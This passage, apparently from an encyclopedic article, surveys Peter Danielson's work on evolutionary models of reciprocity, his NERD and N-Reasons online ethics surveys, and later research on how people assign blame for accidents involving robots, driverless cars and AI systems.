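A modeler can let these preferences evolve to see which would last. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a later paper on such models, calls this the indirect evolutionary approach. Players choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but the game's payoffs alone determine how many descendants they have. The generous player may be content to lose a point to the mean one, but will leave fewer descendants as a result.

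In the general account given by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan, a wide variety of reciprocal preferences can survive this kind of selection. They conjectured that fewer would survive once reciprocal players had to compete with one another. Danielson tested the conjecture with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple programs interact. His models let players with different reciprocal preferences meet in a variety of games. He wrote them in JScheme, a version of the programming language Lisp that runs on Java.

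Danielson found that reciprocity is necessary but not sufficient for the best cooperation. The table shows why this is plausible. Without reciprocity, any player altruistic enough to cooperate does so with everyone, and defectors exploit it. Even with reciprocity, two mean players defect against each other, and the generous player loses to the mean one. Good cooperation also requires suitable levels of altruism, which depend on who else is in the population.

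Danielson describes three patterns that emerged from the competition. One was a race to the "moral high ground", which can start when players reward altruism in others. For example, if a moderate player cooperates only with players whose altruism is above 0.3, a player at 0.25 would gain by having descendants at 0.35. If the other players then become more demanding, later descendants need still more altruism to win their cooperation.

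In another pattern, preferences kept changing in unstable cycles. The three players above could produce such a cycle. In a population without mean players, generous and moderate players score the same, so generous ones can become common by chance. A few mean players can then multiply by exploiting them. As the generous players die out, the moderate players recover because they defect against mean ones, and the cycle can begin again.

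Hierarchies appeared when Danielson implemented reciprocal mechanisms, and he attributed the hierarchies to players "exploiting fellow cooperators". The reciprocal cooperator of 1992 already exploited fellow cooperators on a small scale. Such exploitation can also reduce the total score, since two players who cooperate get 4 points between them, while an exploiter and its victim get 3.

Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, we should expect the interactions that evolve around it to be "complex, non-optimal, and resistant to change". This is much less optimistic than his 1992 book. He had since found that cooperators can also treat one another badly, and that selection does not necessarily correct this.

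### How much depends on the modeler

The results of evolutionary models still depend on the modeler's choices. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* identifies assumptions that shape earlier results on evolved preferences. Many models require players always to make the best response given their preferences and beliefs, which rules out players who commit to an action even when another would serve them better. If the modeler allows such commitments, caring about others is no longer the only stable outcome.

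Many models also exclude some possible preferences, which rules out a strategy called the "secret handshake". Players who use it recognize one another and cooperate among themselves, but behave like everybody else toward outsiders. A few of them can therefore invade a population stuck in mutual defection. Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 2007 that if every possible preference can arise, a stable population must be efficient. The theorem covers only stable populations and does not guarantee that one will form, so it is compatible with Danielson's cycles, even though it seems to conflict with his "non-optimal" cooperation. A lasting hierarchy would be harder to reconcile with the theorem, and might depend on which preferences or mechanisms the model left out.

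Later models support Danielson's view that reciprocity is not enough, and they add strategies or groups that earlier models left out. In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues studied "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that modelers usually ignore. When they included it, repeated interaction no longer reliably supported cooperation. Competition between groups did not reliably support it either, but the two together did, producing cooperation within groups and uncooperative reciprocity between them. They found the same pattern in an experiment with people in Papua New Guinea, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of the model.

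Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, dropped the assumption that each person belongs to only one cooperative group. In their models, people help those with a reputation for helping, but a good reputation in a small group can undermine cooperation in a larger one. For example, an official who gives jobs to her cousins may seem loyal to her family but dishonest to her fellow citizens.

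Orr complained more generally about simulations whose starting conditions are so specific that it is hard to imagine them occurring naturally. He thought the 1998 volume had this problem less than most such work, and he welcomed its one experiment on human subjects, by Peter Kollock, as a way to find out whether simulated behavior occurs in real life. The 2002 models are also hard to check. Danielson described them in prose and mathematics, but no public copy of the code is known, so anyone who wants to vary his assumptions has to rebuild the models.

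### What evolves and what is right

Even a perfectly realistic evolutionary model would not settle whether the behavior it explains is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes between using evolution to explain where moral behavior came from and using it to justify moral claims. The distinction matters for Danielson's hierarchies, in which selection favored players who exploited cooperators. This explains why the exploitation lasted, but it gives the victims no reason to accept it. In the terms of his 1986 paper, success under selection depends on what an Egoist cares about, each player's own score. A Universalist would look at the total score, and somebody who cared about equality would look at the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

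In a 1995 review, Danielson wrote that game theory in the strict sense is "as morally neutral as arithmetic". He thought its popularization was far from neutral, because it matters whether people learn to see social life as a contest over fixed winnings or as a search for deals that benefit everyone. On this view, simulations can change what people think is possible but can't show what is morally right.

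Danielson expected science to change ethics. In a 2007 commentary on the economist Herbert Gintis's plan to unify the behavioral sciences, he argued that a unified science would raise the standards for moral theories and deprive philosophers of easy targets, such as the claim that everyone is selfish. It would also supply methods "to construct a better ethics", above all the close combination of theory and experiment. The word "construct" implies that philosophers would still have work to do after the experiments. The phrase leaves open the standard by which the new ethics would be better, and evolutionary success can't be that standard if it also favors exploitation.

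Some current researchers take their moral standard from existing ethical theories rather than from evolutionary selection. The Digital Terraria Lab's *Simulations for Artificial Life and Machine Ethics* describes a group that translates such theories into algorithms and tests them in simulated societies to see what happens when agents follow them.

Danielson's own models also lacked an adequate account of culture, and he came to see this as a problem for the whole field. In *Ethics, evolution and culture*, Mesoudi and Danielson (2008) argued that evolutionary ethics and moral psychology did not adequately explain how culture affects which norms people hold and how widely they hold them. This gap matters most where technology or society changes quickly. Payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma do not show what people will accept from a new technology, so Danielson had to ask them.

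## Surveys on the ethics of robots and other technologies

Danielson's group opened its first online survey to the public in July 2004, while he still had a grant for modeling. He does not seem to have explained in any one place why he turned to real respondents, but the group's papers give some idea. *NERD and Norms* (the publisher's online edition is dated 2022, but the paper is older) compares the group's methods with those of Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms through laboratory experiments. It lists "more realistic ethical decisions than is allowed by games" as one advantage of surveys.

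Danielson wanted to study how new technology changes people's ethical views. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma knows what each outcome is worth to her, but someone deciding whether the state should screen couples for a hereditary disease must first work out what is at stake, and she may change her answer when a new test becomes available. Genomics, the study of an organism's whole set of genes, was a good field for studying such changes, and it was also where grants were available.

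### NERD

The project was called NERD, for "Norms Evolving in Response to Dilemmas". *A Web-based Instrument to Model Social Norms* (Ahmad, Bailey et al., 2006) describes the first survey. The team included Rana Ahmad, then Danielson's doctoral student; Edwin Levy and Holly Longstaff from the Centre for Applied Ethics; Hadi Dowlatabadi, who held a research chair in applied mathematics and global change; Jennifer Bailey from forestry; and Zosia Bornik from resource management. They worked within Michael Burgess's project "Democracy, Ethics, and Genomics".

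They doubted that ordinary polls could measure opinion on an unfamiliar technology, because people may not have an opinion yet and will give whatever answer comes to mind. Focus groups let people think aloud, but each has only about a dozen members and can cost thousands of dollars. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls gather up to 500 people with experts for a weekend and cost even more.

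NERD's first survey retold the history of β-thalassemia in Cyprus as fiction. Over about forty years, this inherited blood disorder went from a minor public health concern to the focus of a screening program for the whole population, and attitudes to abortion and prenatal testing changed. Participants answered twelve questions in a fixed order and could not go back. The first was about a modest research program that might save five infants in every thousand births, and later ones were about screening, prenatal testing and abortion. Each page began with the government's decision on the previous question and any new technology that had become available since.

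Participants answered on a scale from "Strong Yes" to "Strong No", or chose "Can't Answer". Before answering, they could consult five fictional advisors: Dr. Getwell on medicine, the Rt. Hon. Funds on costs and policy, Prof. Considerate on ethics and religion, an advocate for Yes, and an advocate for No. Participants seem to have used the advisors to hear opposing views. On most of the questions where "Strong Yes" was the most common answer, the No advocate got the most visits.

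A random half of the participants could also see how earlier members of their group had answered. This let Danielson test whether people copied one another's principles, as the players in his simulations had. Seeing others' answers had a weaker effect than the team had predicted. Participants who saw them gave more "Strong Yes" answers, while those who did not leaned more toward "Weak Yes" and "Neutral". Those who did not see others' answers also consulted the advisors more often and wrote more comments. Perhaps some people used the majority's view as a substitute for advice.

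The team was more worried that, on almost every question, the most popular answer was close to the decision the government in the story went on to make. The exception was premarital screening, where 62% chose "Strong No". Participants answered before they learned each decision, so they were not copying it, but they may have guessed it from the story so far. To test this, the team was preparing a version in which the government made the opposite choices. A more mundane explanation is that the government in the script mostly did what participants already thought sensible.

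The NERD survey cost about $8,000, an eighth as much as the project's other methods, which made it cheap enough to reach a large public. It attracted 1,042 visitors in five months, but the consent form came at the end and only 408 people agreed to let the team keep their answers. That raised the cost per participant from $7.80 to $19.60. The participants had also selected themselves, and nearly all of those who stated their education had been to college or university, so the survey could not show what Canadians in general thought.

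### How N-Reasons works

In NERD, participants could leave a comment if they liked, and almost one in four did. The team's next idea was to let participants supply the advice as well, with some democratic way of sorting good advice from bad. N-Reasons, the later platform, works roughly like this:

1. The participant reads a short scenario and a question.
2. She chooses Yes, Neutral or No.
3. She has to support her choice with a reason. She can write her own or select reasons that others have written. If she selects several, the program divides her vote among them.
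4. The program adds up the votes for each reason and shows the totals to later participants, with the leading reasons ranked.

The program also divides participants into groups, which averaged 53 people in the robot survey. A typical participant saw four to six ranked reasons on a page, few enough to read. Without the groups and the option of agreeing with another participant, she might have seen 20 to 40 unordered comments.

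In *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*, Danielson (2015) shows how much work this saves the researcher. His Robot Ethics Survey had 826 participants, who could have produced 826 separate comments on each question. On the question about an autonomous train, only 112 reasons received a vote from anyone other than their authors. Danielson also wanted each participant, ideally, to choose in light of everyone else's choices and reasons, which he saw as a practical version of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

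Participants can vote for reasons that others have posted, so their answers are not independent. If 20 people vote for a reason, they might not all have thought of it themselves, and a reason posted early has longer to collect votes. Danielson noticed that small groups could settle on one reason and never propose an alternative. The vote counts therefore show which reasons people will accept when they see them, which is useful for public deliberation but makes it hard to measure how common a belief is.

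### The autonomous train

The Robot Ethics Survey had nine questions, mostly about robots in war and peace and robots and animals. Danielson advertised the first version on the internet and used the second in 13 classes at UBC. He analyzed the first version with the roboticists AJung Moon and Machiel Van der Loos in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (2012), a paper for a robotics journal. The paper includes a question on whether anyone should develop lethally armed autonomous aircraft. The leading reasons all supported No and appealed to the principle that a human being must be responsible for such decisions.

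That paper discussed the train question only briefly because the answers looked like protest votes. Danielson returned to them in 2015. The question was a version of the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man, although one person dies to save five in both cases.

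Danielson used the side-track version of the trolley problem but made the train the decision-maker. Only 37% of his participants said that it should divert. In a study by the legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail, 90% approved when a human bystander did the same thing. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Danielson's participants could read one another's protests and join in. One explanation for the gap of 53 percentage points is that many of his participants refused to accept the dilemma, as their written reasons show.

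| Reason | Its author's vote |
|---|---|
| The train can stop, or there should be a way to stop it | Neutral or No |
| Ideally the train stops, but otherwise it should turn | Neutral |
| Everyone on the tracks is at fault, so save the larger number | Yes |
| The five on the main track are at fault | No |

The most popular reasons all held that the train should stop, and each received at least a quarter of the votes in its group. Danielson called this wishful thinking, because a heavy train at high speed can't stop in time. Such reasons also undermine the usual interpretation of trolley surveys, in which a Yes vote means that a person is weighing outcomes and a No vote means that she is respecting rights or duties. Voting No because the train should have better brakes doesn't show that she is doing either.

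Danielson found it strangest that participants blamed the people on the tracks. They gave this as a reason for voting both Yes and No, so two participants could share the moral principle that the guilty should bear the harm, yet vote in opposite ways because they blamed different people.

Danielson considered whether the "just world" hypothesis, rather than anything about robots, explained why people blamed the victims. This hypothesis is the psychologist Melvin Lerner's idea that people like to think victims somehow deserve what happens to them. If this were the explanation, people should also blame the victims when a human makes the decision. Erik Thulin, a student in the group, had already put the human version of the problem on N-Reasons, using participants he paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Almost half of them (36 of 73) chose a single reason that supported Yes but assumed that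 diverting the trolley would avoid the problem altogether. So people denied the dilemma in the human version too, but nobody blamed the victims.

Danielson considered this comparison the most tentative part of the paper. Thulin's participants came from a different pool, and his other questions were about experimental philosophy, not robots. The design of N-Reasons also matters. One person who blames the victims can give the idea to everyone who comes later, so its absence among 73 people may mean only that nobody happened to suggest it.

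The idea for the third experiment came from some software engineers who heard Danielson present the first two at a conference in Vancouver in 2013 and suggested that he give participants an engineer to blame. He added a question about a driverless car that accidentally kills a child, and put it to five classes. Participants could easily have answered that nobody was responsible, because the wording made it clear that the car had not chosen the death, but most held someone responsible. The most popular reason was that the parents, the child or the maker of the car was to blame, and the next was that the parents or guardians were.

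He warned against reading too much into these results. The groups were very small, many people skipped the question, and the answers varied widely from class to class. Asking who was responsible also prompts people to name somebody. People often blame parents when a child runs into the road, so without a matching question about a human driver, it's hard to tell whether the machine affected the answers.

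### Blaming the victim

Danielson drew an ethical warning from these results. Many writers on robots hold that only humans can be responsible for morally important decisions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for instance, argues that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons unless someone can answer for what they do. This principle is meant to keep such machines out of use. But if they are used anyway, people who still insist on finding a responsible human may settle on whoever is nearby, including the person the machine has hurt. Danielson, who did not think this made the victims responsible, considered it a perverse effect that should worry supporters of the principle.

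Danielson's data don't establish that the principle causes the blame. To show that, he would have needed to find that participants who accept the principle blame victims more than those who reject it. Sparrow could also reply that he wants a commander or a manufacturer to answer for a weapon, and that blaming a bystander misapplies his principle. This is a good philosophical reply, but it would not help a victim whose neighbors or jurors misapply the principle.

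Researchers who later studied automated driving have mostly examined instead whether people blame the machine more or less than a human driver, and their results appear to conflict. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado gave 198 people and then 317 others stories in which either a human or a machine made the same driving mistake. Overall, people blamed the machine more. They also thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so they did not blame it more because they had expected it to drive better. Franklin and colleagues thought that people might hold machines to a higher standard.

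Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, found something similar with dilemmas in which a car can save either its occupant or pedestrians. Whatever the car did, participants thought the action was easier to justify if a human was driving. Giving the car a name, "Alina", and describing it as if it had a mind narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

Awad, Levine and their colleagues got the opposite result in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In their stories, a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If only one of them makes a mistake, people blame that one. If both do, people blame the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study but by under 3 in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Having a human partner also reduces the blame placed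 on the machine. As the main driver, the machine scored 68 for blame and causal responsibility when its backup was another machine, and 57 when its backup was a person.

These findings are compatible. People blame a machine that drives alone more than a human who drives alone, but they shift some of the machine's blame to a human in the car. Danielson suspected a similar shift, though to a bystander rather than to a driver who has made a mistake. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), earlier studies found that people hold even the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expect occupants to foresee the danger. The paper also cites a study in which people blamed manufacturers and the government more when the car drove itself.

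*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, reports three experiments in Britain with 452 participants in all. They compared how much people blamed an autonomous system and a professional driver, both with excellent safety records. When the vehicle illegally crossed solid white lines to avoid a hazard, blame averaged 4.5 out of 10 for the system and 3.9 for the human. People also blamed the system more when the vehicle obeyed the law and stayed in its lane. When crossing the lines was legal, they blamed the system more only in emergencies.

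In the experiment where the vehicle stayed in its lane, one scenario had a pedestrian step suddenly into the road. Participants mostly blamed third parties like this pedestrian more than the vehicle, whether a human or a machine was driving. This makes Danielson's driverless car result seem less specific to machines, because people will blame a victim whose own mistake contributed to the accident. His scenario with people on the tracks supports his theory better, unless participants assumed that those people should not have been there.

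Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing his warning, though they studied generative AI rather than driving. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, they asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the user of an AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. In one of the four stories, criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice. The victims had posted videos that made the cloning possible and had failed to check the call. About 36% of the jurors gave some of the fault to the AI. The experimenters then told all the jurors that an AI system can't be at fault because the law does not treat it as a person, and asked them to divide the fault again.

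Unlike Danielson's surveys, this study introduces a rule of human responsibility between one answer and the next. Among the answers that had blamed the AI, the blame "leaked" to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the calculation. This range combines victims and users, although a careless user may well deserve more blame. Even a small share of the blame can cost a victim a lot of money. Under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim with a loss of $100,000 who is 1% at fault gets nothing, whereas under comparative negligence she would get $99,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that the victim can recover all her damages from either.

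### Moral machines

Danielson had already argued in 2009 that arrangements for assigning responsibility affect what engineers should build. He reviewed Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* that year for *Nature* and *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In the latter, he used the example of the "black box" data recorder, which was then standard in airplanes and increasingly common in trucks, but rare in private cars. A recorder has to be sturdy, but someone also needs a reason to install it. A company that owns trucks wants to know what its drivers are doing, while a private owner who drives her own car has little interest in a device that may give evidence against her.

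Danielson liked the general framework of Wallach and Allen's book, including its modest standard for a moral machine, which must monitor the harm it may do but need not be conscious. He objected to their term "(ro)bots", which covered both physical robots and software, because some of these machines must act urgently and others need not. The control system of a power grid may have to act before a human can intervene, but a company that collects personal data can't use lack of time to justify avoiding human oversight.

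He also thought that Wallach and Allen made too much of autonomy. They asked how to give independent machines a sense of right and wrong, but sometimes it is better to make the machine less independent or to keep people out of its way. Surgeons control surgical robots closely throughout an operation, and factories separate their robots from most workers. He pointed out that elevators are a sort of robot train, and that they raise no trolley problems because their enclosed shafts keep people off the tracks.

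This example makes his later treatment of the survey seem a little harsh. Some participants had answered that there should be a way to stop the train. This was wishful as an answer to the question, but it was also a comment on the design of trains, and much the same point that Danielson had made about elevators.

Third, he disagreed with using human morality as the model. He thought that a special-purpose robot might need only a special-purpose morality, and cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin's plan to build the international rules of war into military robots. Such a robot could also do without some human rights. Because it is expendable, it cannot plead self-defense for firing on a possible threat, as a soldier can. Danielson did not go on to endorse lethal robots. He thought Sparrow had made a good case that a few soldiers could not oversee a large number of them, so the robots would have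 to make moral decisions on their own. He noted without comment that Sparrow wanted a ban.

All of this concerns machines with limited jobs. The review mentions the computer scientist Bill Joy's prediction of robotic disasters and the roboticist Hans Moravec's "dream of machine transcendence" only as a contrast to Wallach and Allen's approach. PhilPeople's list of Danielson's publications includes machine ethics and the philosophy of artificial intelligence among his interests, but no title on advanced AI. Its latest entry is a 2015 paper on attitudes to radical life extension.
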